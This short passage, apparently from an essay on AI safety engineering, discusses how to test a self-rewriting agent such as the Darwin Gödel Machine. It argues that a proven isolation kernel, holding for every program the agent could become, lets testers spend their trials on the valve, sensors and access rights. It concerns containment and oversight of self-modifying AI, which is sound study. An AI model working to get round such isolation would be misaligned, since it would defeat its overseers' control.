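Each trial of an agent that keeps rewriting itself should cover a whole sequence of rewrites, because the final agent may have little in common with the first. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so 300 runs in sequence would take more than eleven years. Testers don't need those runs if the isolation holds for every program the agent could become, as the kernel's does. They can then use their trials to check the valve, the sensors and the access rights, which the proof takes as given.
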